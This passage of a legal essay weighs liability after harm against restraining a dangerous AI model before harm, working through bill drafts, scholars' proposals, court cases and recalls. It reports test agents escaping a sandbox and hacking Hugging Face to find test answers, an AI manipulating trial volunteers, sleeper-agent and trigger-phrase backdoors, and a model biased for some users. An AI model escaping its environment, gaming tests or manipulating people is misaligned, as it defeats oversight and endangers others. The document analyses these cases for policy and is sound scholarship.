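Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators rewrote much of it. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue over an inadequate safety plan when nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like. It said its leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that regulators might be wrong about what prevents a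 catastrophe.

Under Anthropic's alternative, companies would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. Companies that doubted the risks could ignore them "at their own peril". After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

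Even Anthropic did not want to wait in every case, as the exception for imminent catastrophe shows. If an audit found that a model would help any user who typed a certain phrase to build a biological weapon, the state could act immediately. The coding assistant would probably not qualify, because a break-in at one hospital is far less serious than the catastrophes in the bill. But if its developer had published a plan promising to repair serious faults before release, the state could act because the silent release broke that plan.

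Legislators accepted many of the changes in August. They dropped a proposed new regulator and largely limited penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could use court injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred, and that a state agency could use its power over compulsory audits to bring back rigid standards.

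Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, and so would miss smaller models in risky settings. The veto therefore did not settle whether the state should have to wait for harm.

In the August letter, Anthropic suggested that detailed rules might make more sense once the industry had better-established practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years (August 2026 to August 2027). Uncertainty about good practice can also be a reason against liability after harm, since a court has to know what a careful developer would have done. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responded to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, who thought that the norms of AI were too new for states to rely on existing tort law.

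### Dynamite, tigers and dogs

Strict liability avoids the question of what a careful developer would have done. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* uses the example of blasting a tunnel, where debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is, and the crew pays for the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

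Frontier AI might meet that test, but courts rarely add to the list. They also tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable in this way for dangerous objects they have sold. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Imposing it would probably require a statute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for catastrophic harms, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

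The law on animals is a closer match for a hidden disposition. Under the traditional English and American rule, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger pays for the injuries it inflicts, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only for harm caused by a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its kind and that the keeper already knew this dog had. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, which is misleading because a keeper can learn of the tendency before the dog bites anyone, for example by seeing it lunge at strangers. Many US states now have stricter statutes on dog bites.

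Knowing that an animal is dangerous does not by itself make its keeper liable. Someone who knows that a dog attacks postmen, and keeps it behind a good fence until it dies, owes nobody damages.

Under a similar rule for AI, a 2% rate of flawed replies would count as normal for a coding assistant, and a 40% rate for hospitals would count as an abnormal tendency. Before the audit revealed that tendency, the developer would be liable to a hospital only for carelessness. Afterwards, it would have to pay for any break-in that resulted from the tendency, even if it had worked hard on a repair. A bank harmed by one of the ordinary flaws would still have to prove carelessness. This is probably the neatest legal form of the idea that knowing about a danger should increase liability for harm without being an offence in itself. Its obvious drawback is that it rewards developers who avoid testing their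 models for dangerous tendencies.

### Weil: paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would treat frontier AI like the tiger, so whether the developer had audited the model would not affect compensation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence law is too narrow because courts examine particular precautions and seldom ask whether the activity was worth its risks. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary. A developer that had run all the standard tests would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil sees the same gap in Anthropic's July proposal, since a company could follow best practice and still release something very dangerous.

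Strict liability does not help when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Weil proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim, in cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The court would make the responsible company compensate them and also pay for the larger disasters that the same kind of misbehaviour might have caused.

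The scheme depends on how often such near misses occur. Suppose there are *k* near misses for every catastrophe, and let *L* again be the loss and *W* the company's wealth. To make the company bear the full expected cost, a court must charge *L*/*k* for each near miss, which the company can pay only if *L* is no more than *k* × *W*. For the $10 billion company with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the scheme would need at least 20 near misses per catastrophe. The company would then have a 20% chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment would equal the expected damage of $2 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, courts could make it expect to pay at most $1 billion, half the expected damage.

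Weil accepts this limit. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he thinks society may need something like the approval process for new drugs. He also points out that a more sophisticated system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would give no warning, and neither would a model whose dangerous behavior had never been triggered. His proposal is therefore weakest for latent dispositions, which audits are meant to find.

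Weil's proposal also gives up part of the advantage of waiting. A court could not act until somebody had suffered harm, but it would then have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that never happened. Judges would need much the same risk estimates as a regulator acting before release, although they would have at least one real failure to study.

### Ramakrishnan: negligence, and why it is not enough

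Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to a broad rule of strict liability. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, have so many uses that such a rule would make their developers pay for almost anything. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. If developers had to pay for thefts like this, they might withhold abilities that benefit many other people. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes blanket strict liability, but grants that many AI harms seem at first to fall outside the other theories of tort.

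The objection is weaker against hidden faults. Nobody benefits from hospital code that is unusually easy to exploit, so holding the developer liable for it would not suppress anything useful. Ramakrishnan himself is open to a form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, if courts classify AI models as products.

Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underestimates negligence law, because a court can hold that releasing a product was careless in itself. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without substantial risk. A developer that released the coding assistant after reading the audit would face the same argument.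 Ramakrishnan thinks it would invite punitive damages if it replied that it had found no way to reduce the danger. Ordinary negligence law therefore already makes developers liable to pay more when they release a model they know is dangerous.

Hospitals might still struggle to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find for the plaintiff based on a clear malfunction, without further evidence of carelessness, so the hospital would not have to reconstruct how the training data produced the fault.

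Strict liability and negligence also affect companies differently when a disaster would bankrupt them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below give his figures, and the others follow from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Company's cost if a court accepts the measures as reasonable care | Expected cost to society |
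|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the company saves money by choosing the basic measures, although society would be much better off with the comprehensive ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the company a reason to do more, because it owes nothing after a disaster if it took reasonable care. This works if courts treat the advanced measures as the minimum for reasonable care, since the company would rather spend a certain $50 million on them than face an expected cost of $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive measures, the company saves money by keeping the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Punitive damages would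 not change this, because a bankrupt company could not pay them. Ramakrishnan concedes that the problem remains severe under negligence.

In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he recommended building on tort law and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now believes highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that independent bodies need legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. One of his reasons is that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Another is that a company facing a ruinous claim may gamble on a riskier product because it has little left to lose. He still considers negligence the best foundation for tort law on AI, but no longer thinks tort law can be the main safeguard.

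### Slabe: a crime that still requires harm

Criminal liability can also depend on harm having occurred. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence modelled on a British one from 2023. Under the British offence, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold in the statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Use inside the company would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

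Prosecutors would not have to find one manager who knew about both the 40% and the hospital contracts. The company would have to explain what it had done with the audit. A company that had never audited the model would also struggle to defend itself, because it could prove little diligence. In this respect the offence improves on the rule for dogs, which favours owners who don't know their dog is dangerous.

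Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful companies along with careless ones. But under his offence, luck can decide which of two equally careless companies is convicted. Of the two developers in the previous section that made the same silent release, a court could convict only the one whose customer lost a patient. People who think it unfair for guilt to depend on luck will still object, but the harm requirement does keep prosecutors from bringing cases on disputed predictions alone.

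### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out general conditions for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It also costs less to run, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation is better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape being sued.

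Anthropic and Weil both rely on developers' superior knowledge, and they are right that a legislature would struggle to write good rules for training a model. But an audit narrows the gap in knowledge. A regulator who has read the report on the coding assistant also knows about the 40%. The developer still knows more about possible repairs, which is a good reason to let it choose the repair but a weak reason to let it release the model unrepaired.

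A large developer could pay for a few break-ins but not for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit without removing it.

Many victims would never sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. A hospital may not know which tool wrote the faulty part of its software. Ramakrishnan adds that victims find it harder to trace an attack to a model whose weights have been published than to one that the developer runs on its own servers while keeping records. Requiring victims to prove causation can therefore reward developers for choosing the riskier kind of release.

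Losses can also be too small or too widely spread to be worth suing over. If faulty code cost each of 10,000 businesses $500, the total would be $5 million, but few would find it worth suing alone. Weil accepts that nobody would have a claim if AI systems interfered with an election. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, even strong claims can take several years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then. Courts would therefore be slow to tell developers what the law expects of them.

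Under Shavell's conditions, waiting makes the most sense when harm is moderate and victims can trace it to a solvent company. A break-in at a hospital may fit that description if investigators can identify the code involved, but harm from a secret loyalty or a disposition to help with weapons does not.

### Why a plaintiff cannot usually sue over risk alone

Tort law normally requires an injury, so a hospital that learned about the audit before any break-in would have little to claim for. Even if Congress created a right to sue without an injury, the federal courts might not hear the case. The Constitution limits them to real disputes, and the Supreme Court interprets that limit to mean that plaintiffs must show a concrete harm.

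The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit, TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this second group could not claim damages, because a risk of future harm is not concrete enough on its own. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and so has no reason to sue.

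A latent disposition resembles the false alert in the unsent file. The hospital would have a better claim if exposure to the risk had already caused it some separate harm. Money spent on precautions may not count as such a harm, since in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Court held that plaintiffs could not create a right to sue by paying to avoid a speculative threat.

The *TransUnion* rule binds only federal courts, so state courts can set their own requirements. The Court also said that people exposed to a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an order to prevent the harm. A government enforcing its own laws does not have to show that it has suffered a loss. *TransUnion* therefore explains why private claims for damages usually have to wait until harm occurs, but it gives regulators no reason to wait.

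### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, AI agents running on those models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

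The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the company's site. The company later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Slabe, who treats the incident as a near miss, warns that similar agents could be pointed at a hospital network or a power grid.

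Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but worked with it to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. The two may have settled the costs privately. Either way, without a lawsuit over the break-in, no court could add punitive damages for the greater danger. Weil's proposal therefore works only if the victim of a warning shot sues.

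Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). It asked for an injunction and alleged that OpenAI's staff either knew about the unauthorised access or were wilfully blind to it. The Californian law it used requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the group argued that responding to the incident had diverted its work and resources.

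California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, faced no such obstacle when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety practices, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint lists earlier incidents involving other organisations. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. If a court accepts this, the earlier escapes would count as warnings to OpenAI, much as a dangerous dog's first lunges warn its owner. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major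 AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe $1.75 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted one violation for every user the company misled.

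Supporters of waiting can fairly say that existing law led to two serious lawsuits within four months. But those lawsuits are mostly about preventing worse incidents, and the state's case rests heavily on the danger to people the agents never reached. Officials did not judge the seriousness of OpenAI's wrongdoing by the small loss at Hugging Face.

Slabe argues that a criminal court should be able to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, but his proposal would allow this only if the damage passed the statutory threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude minor accidents might also exclude this incident, while a low one would cover many ordinary software failures.

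The incident also weakens the claim that developers are the best judges of their own risks. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

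## The case for restraining the model instead of punishing its maker

A regulator who believes the audit of the coding assistant could take the assistant off the market without deciding whether its developer did anything wrong. This would protect hospitals before any attack, and nobody would get a criminal record because of a prediction. Supporters of this position borrow most of their arguments from critics of preventive justice, who wrote mainly about terrorists, burglars and rowdy neighbours. Many of those arguments apply to punishing the developer, though few apply to restraining the model.

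### The duty to protect and the duty to be just

In their major 2014 study, *Preventive Justice*, the Oxford law professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that a state must protect people from harm. Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015) explains that they think the state also owes justice to the people it coerces, and that they fear states usually put protection first when the two duties conflict. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, quote their account of this justice, which includes the presumption of innocence, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and coercion only as a last resort.

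Zedner gave one reason for these limits in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*. Punishing people before they do wrong denies them the chance to remain innocent, which the philosopher Saul Smilansky called the "window of moral opportunity". The coding assistant's developer has such a window between reading the audit and releasing the product, when it might repair the model, warn hospitals or cancel the launch. A state that punished the developer on the day of the finding would be punishing it for a release that might never happen.

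Lee's *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences* discusses several limits that Ashworth and Zedner place on preventive offences. Under one, the case for criminalising conduct is weaker the less serious the harm and the further the conduct is from it, partly because people can still change their minds. Leaving the assistant on a server is a long way from a patient's death. Releasing it is closer, though a hacker still has to find and use a flaw. Ashworth and Zedner also object to convicting people of remote offences for recklessness alone. A manager who released the assistant silently would normally be reckless at most, so this objection would apply unless the danger to patients was fairly direct.

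Another limit on criminal law is that the state should use it only when milder measures cannot prevent the harm. If an order to withdraw the assistant would protect hospitals as well as a prosecution would, the state should choose the order. Lee reports that the theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch are less keen on this principle because criminal law also exists to condemn wrongdoing. Hiding the 40% from hospitals may deserve condemnation even after the assistant is off the market. The principle is therefore a good reason to withdraw the assistant first, but it does not rule out a later prosecution.

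### Husak's five conditions

The philosopher Douglas Husak noticed that people who oppose new criminal laws usually argue that the laws will not work, which does not defend anyone's rights. In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), he proposed five conditions for punishing conduct that creates only a risk of harm, but he did not claim that meeting all five would be enough to justify an offence.

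He starts from the principle that a state may punish people for risking a result only if it could punish them for causing it on purpose. Deliberately failing to save money is not a crime, so it cannot be a crime to do something that makes saving less likely. Deliberately endangering patients through a hospital's software is a crime, so the coding assistant meets this condition. The model that Haselhorst and colleagues built to slant its politics for certain users would not, because people may lawfully argue for a political view. Auditors report many dispositions like this that are unwelcome but would be legal in a person.

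Husak also requires a high degree of culpability. Selling a gun makes a gun crime more likely, but many sales are permissible, so the seller should not be guilty unless he has a sufficiently culpable state of mind about the crime itself. Wanting the crime to happen is clearly enough. Husak is unsure whether knowledge or recklessness is enough, and the silent release falls under one of those two. He admits that his condition would have radical implications for drunk driving, since courts can convict drunk drivers who were not negligent about causing an accident. Few people would give up the laws that allow these convictions, which is some evidence that the condition is too strict.

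The conduct must also increase the risk, and Husak points out that whether it does depends on what it is compared with. Using contraceptives raises the chance of pregnancy compared with abstinence, but not compared with unprotected sex. If hospital programmers working without the assistant wrote exploitable code half the time (an invented figure), the assistant, at 40%, would make hospitals slightly safer, even though it serves them far worse than it serves banks. The auditors compared the model's hospital code with its other code, so somebody should still find out what hospitals would use instead before blaming the developer or withdrawing the model.

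The last two conditions concern timing. The conduct must be close enough to the harm, so someone who orders a disguise for a robbery has not yet done enough to be punished. People who voluntarily abandon a crime should also usually escape liability. Husak endorses this condition only tentatively, because a burglar who enters a house and then changes his mind is still guilty of burglary. Both conditions favour a developer that shelves the assistant or recalls it before anyone gets hurt.

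Husak later developed a broader theory in *Overcriminalization* (2008). A review of the book distinguishes principles that criminal law already accepts, such as wrongfulness and desert, from principles that need an independent defence. Lee describes one that needs such a defence, that an offence should be no wider than necessary. Husak thinks legislators who want to punish drug use because it leads to child abuse should limit the offence to people who have children of a certain age. By the same reasoning, a rule about the coding assistant should apply to its use in hospitals before it applies to anything else.

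### Crimes that somebody else commits

Simester and von Hirsch worry about offences in which the harm depends on another person's later choice. They argue that when a court convicts someone, it tells the public that the person did wrong, so people have a moral right not to be convicted for conduct that was not wrong. Ferzan (2013) reviewed their book, *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs*, in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*.

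Legislators commonly weigh how serious and likely a harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, while respecting rights such as privacy. Simester and von Hirsch think this protects liberty too little, because a large enough harm will always outweigh it. For remote harms, they also require "normative involvement" in the later crime. Encouraging or advising a criminal counts, and so does supplying a product whose core function is harmful, such as a military flamethrower, but supplying a car does not.

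The coding assistant's core function is to write software, so selling it does not involve the developer in a hacker's crimes, whereas selling a model built to help people make nerve gas would involve the developer in its users' crimes. This core-function test is less helpful for the hidden fault, because neither the developer nor its customers want the assistant to write exploitable hospital code. If releasing the assistant is wrong, it is because the developer takes an unreasonable risk with other people's safety. Ferzan complains that Simester and von Hirsch give no guidance on when a risk is unreasonable.

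They also argue that punishing people for a harmless act because they might later do something harmful treats adults like children who cannot resist temptation. The same objection could be raised against a law that banned keeping the unrepaired model to prevent the developer from one day releasing it.

Ferzan goes further with the example of Bob, who buys burglar's tools and intends to use them. She thinks punishing him while he can still decide not to break in rests on a prediction. But she would let the state stop him, because someone who has started to act on a criminal plan cannot complain if others take the plan seriously. Supporters of restraining the model need a similar distinction between punishing and stopping, but Ferzan's relies on Bob's bad intention, and a developer whose model went wrong by accident has none.

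Duff and Marshall (2015) identify a related ambiguity in the harm principle, the liberal idea that a state may coerce people only on account of harm to others. Some versions let the state act whenever its purpose is to prevent harm, while others require that the person's own conduct cause or risk the harm. Seizing an unreleased model from a careful developer might prevent harm, but the developer has not yet put the public at risk, so only the looser versions clearly allow it.

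### Harcourt and the pull of prediction

The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the harm principle had stopped limiting anything, because supporters of almost any law could point to some harm. Ferzan agrees that the principle has been stretched too far. Legislators could connect almost any capable AI model with a possible harm, so the possibility of harm would not distinguish the coding assistant from other capable models.

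In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt examines the statistical tools that police and courts use to estimate who will offend. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote his complaint that the success of these tools has made theories of punishment that suit them "seem more natural". The tools came from disciplines such as sociology and psychology, which are not concerned with what makes a punishment just. Harcourt wants people to decide first what justifies punishment, and only then whether to use prediction.

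Auditors can measure how often a model writes flawed code, but they have no comparable test for how much blame its developer deserves. A legislature might therefore treat every developer whose model writes flawed code more than 30% of the time as guilty, because that is easy to check. This would punish a company that had just discovered the problem in the same way as one that had hidden it for a year.

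In *Against Prevention*, Sapir thinks Harcourt's critique applies to clinicians' predictions as much as to statistical ones. If the objection to prediction rests on broader grounds, he adds, it also raises questions about practices officials call "regulatory" or "preventive" instead of punitive. If he is right, the state cannot avoid the critique just by calling a model's withdrawal a safety measure.

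### How far the sceptics can go

Cornford's *Inchoate Criminality* considers three worries about offences that apply before any harm occurs. People may not deserve conviction, the offences may restrict liberty too much, and the state might prevent the harm better outside criminal law. None is very persuasive against an offence of silent release. A manager who knows about the 40% and tells no hospital has done something blameworthy. Having to warn customers is a small loss of liberty. And if withdrawal is the only consequence, a developer that hides an audit risks little more than losing sales it should not have been making.

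The same worries apply much more strongly to punishing the developer when the disposition is discovered. The developer may have done nothing wrong by then, and a conviction would achieve little that an order could not. Cornford's advice to be cautious about each offence, without rejecting them all, therefore suits the case of the coding assistant.

The seriousness of the harm matters too. Sorell, in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, defends even very intrusive measures to prevent terrorist mass killing, but he objects to stretching the category of serious crime to cover much lesser offences. A disposition to help with biological weapons would justify more intrusive measures than a disposition to write poor billing software would.

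*Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* makes the opposite objection to Husak, that his theory may legitimise the laws he wanted to limit. It argues that new British offences on terrorism and money laundering satisfy his conditions once people see them as protecting vulnerable potential victims. Hospital patients are highly vulnerable, so a legislature determined to punish developers before any harm occurs could probably describe its offence in a way that met those conditions.

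### A model has no innocence to lose

Many critics of preventive offences think the state is really punishing people for being dangerous. Alonso Rimo (2021), in *Is Prevention Better than Cure?*, cites a Spanish offence of owning a container designed to hide counterfeit money while intending to put such money into circulation. The owner can go to prison for almost eight years even if they have no counterfeit money. Alonso Rimo contrasts laws like this with a criminal law that judges people by their acts rather than by what they are.

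Nobody owes a model that kind of respect. Testing what the coding assistant is disposed to do is a sensible way to judge it, just as engineers test a car's brakes before anyone needs to stop suddenly. The assistant also has no window of moral opportunity, because it will not reconsider its habits when its work involves a hospital. Withdrawing it condemns nobody, whereas convicting the developer would publicly declare that the developer had done wrong.

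The difference affects how sure the state needs to be. Someone who would rather acquit ten guilty people than convict one innocent person should convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a model can compare costs more directly. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent if the finding is right, multiplied by the probability that the finding is right, exceeds the cost of withdrawal. If a month off the market would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of damage, the chance that the auditors are right would need to be more than 20%.

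This reasoning becomes dangerous when the possible harm is huge. If *H* were $200 billion, a chance of one in 100,000 would justify the same withdrawal, and a regulator could block almost any model by imagining a large enough harm. Simester and von Hirsch raised the same problem about weighing harm against liberty. So although a model has no rights, the people who make and use it still need protection against restrictions based on weak evidence.

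When a model is restrained, the developer loses income, its staff may lose their jobs, and a small clinic may lose the only tool that keeps its booking system working. These losses belong in *C*, but they differ from the wrong of condemning an innocent person, because the state can compensate people for lost income much more easily than for an undeserved conviction.

Carvalho's main criticism of Ashworth and Zedner is that they extend the principles of punishment to prevention without examining closely enough what makes prevention legitimate. Each principle should therefore be argued for again before it is applied to a product recall. Ashworth and Zedner's book also does not cover measures that remove an option instead of threatening a penalty. Beyleveld and Brownsword give the example of supermarket trolleys that lock when somebody tries to take them out of bounds, and they would allow such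 measures if they are compatible with the community's moral principles. A filter that stopped the coding assistant from answering hospitals would work much like the trolley's lock.

Public health officials sometimes quarantine patients like the one in Duff's example, who has done nothing wrong but could infect visitors. Quarantine seriously restricts the patient's freedom, but officials can isolate a dangerous model and leave its developer free to go on working.

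### Injunctions and recalls

Courts can already act before harm occurs. In England, someone who fears an injury can ask for a *quia timet* injunction to prevent it. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer worried that chemical waste heaped upstream would eventually leak into the river and ruin his business. The judge refused the order because the danger was not imminent. The owners could still prevent a leak, and within ten years scientists might find a way to make the liquid harmless. A developer could make a similar argument about a fault its engineers were trying to repair, provided it had not yet released the model.

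American courts set a similar hurdle. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, each hospital that used the coding assistant had about a 5% chance of a break-in through one of its flaws. One hospital suing alone would probably fail, but a state suing on behalf of 500 hospitals would have a much stronger case because it could expect about 25 break-ins.

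An injunction binds people, and a developer that disobeys one can be punished for contempt of court. American law also allows the government to sue certain goods directly, as it did in *United States v. Ninety-Five Barrels (More or Less) Alleged Apple Cider Vinegar* (1924). Although the maker still loses the goods, such a suit comes closer than an injunction to restraining a thing without judging its maker.

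Product recalls are the most familiar tool. US law requires carmakers to recall vehicles with a safety defect even if nobody has been hurt. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could take them through a stop sign without fully stopping. The company knew of no related deaths or injuries and did not agree with the regulator's analysis, but it sent the cars a software update. The regulator got the software changed without having to prove that Tesla was to blame.

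A developer that runs the coding assistant on its own servers could withdraw it just as quickly, or block only hospital requests. If it has published the model's weights, a recall will not retrieve copies that others have downloaded, so restraint works best before publication. The repair is also less certain to work than Tesla's, since safety training failed to remove the sleeper agents' behaviour.

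### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where necessary and appropriate. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

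The Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal without proving fault. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to the position that the state should restrain the model first and punish the developer only for disobeying.

Before it asks the developer for anything, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with it and make any resulting safety commitments legally binding. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, they must give the developer at least ten working days to respond.

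These powers may not cover the coding assistant. The Commission can ask for safety measures if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, a term the Act reserves for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Article 93 does not expressly attach that condition to withdrawing a model, so lawyers could argue about how much evidence the Commission needs. The powers also focus on models on the market, so they may not reach a model that a company uses only in-house, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

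### The American withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a blunter tool, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

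An executive order from the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice because the government has shown that it can take a model away from a company. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

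The episode is good evidence that a government can restrain leading models quickly without convicting anybody. But export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and they are a poor substitute for a law on dangerous models. An ordinary licensing system publishes its conditions, so applicants can find out what they must do. After the 19-day withdrawal, other developers could not look up which findings would lead to another withdrawal, or what would end it.

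### When a measure that is not a punishment feels like one

Ashworth and Zedner have seen something similar in English law, where Ashworth puts the number of preventive orders at about 25 (Tzannetaki and Billis, 2020, *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*). For example, the police might ask a court to keep someone who could be a danger to children away from swimming pools. The court applies civil rules, which are less demanding than those of a criminal trial. But anyone who breaks a condition without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, often with a maximum sentence of five years, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that he meant to break it.

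Zedner gave the example of orders that cover a public place instead of a person. A notice on a lamppost may be the only warning. Someone who sleeps, drinks or swears there can be fined £50. If he does not pay, the fine can rise to £1,000 in court, and if he still does not pay, he can end up in prison. She and Ashworth call this "under-criminalisation", because the state imposes something like a punishment without the protections of a criminal trial.

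Ferzan reports that Simester and von Hirsch also object that orders of this type let a judge in effect write a criminal law for one person, whereas elected legislators should write laws that apply to everyone. Alonso Rimo describes an older Italian version of such orders. Two people who agree to commit a crime but never act on the agreement are not guilty, but a court can still subject them to a "security measure" if it considers them socially dangerous.

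A withdrawal order could go wrong in the same ways. An official might issue it against one company on fairly weak evidence, and an engineer who started up an old copy for a routine test might then commit an offence without realising. If the assistant earned $100 million a year, six months off the market would cost $50 million in revenue, probably far more than a court would fine the company for reckless endangerment. Cuellar (2015) argues that no stable line separates criminal enforcement from the regulation of risk, since both aim to prevent harm, although the type of sanction remains an important difference. The order targets an artefact, which answers the objection about condemning people for what they might do, but it could still be costly and unfair.

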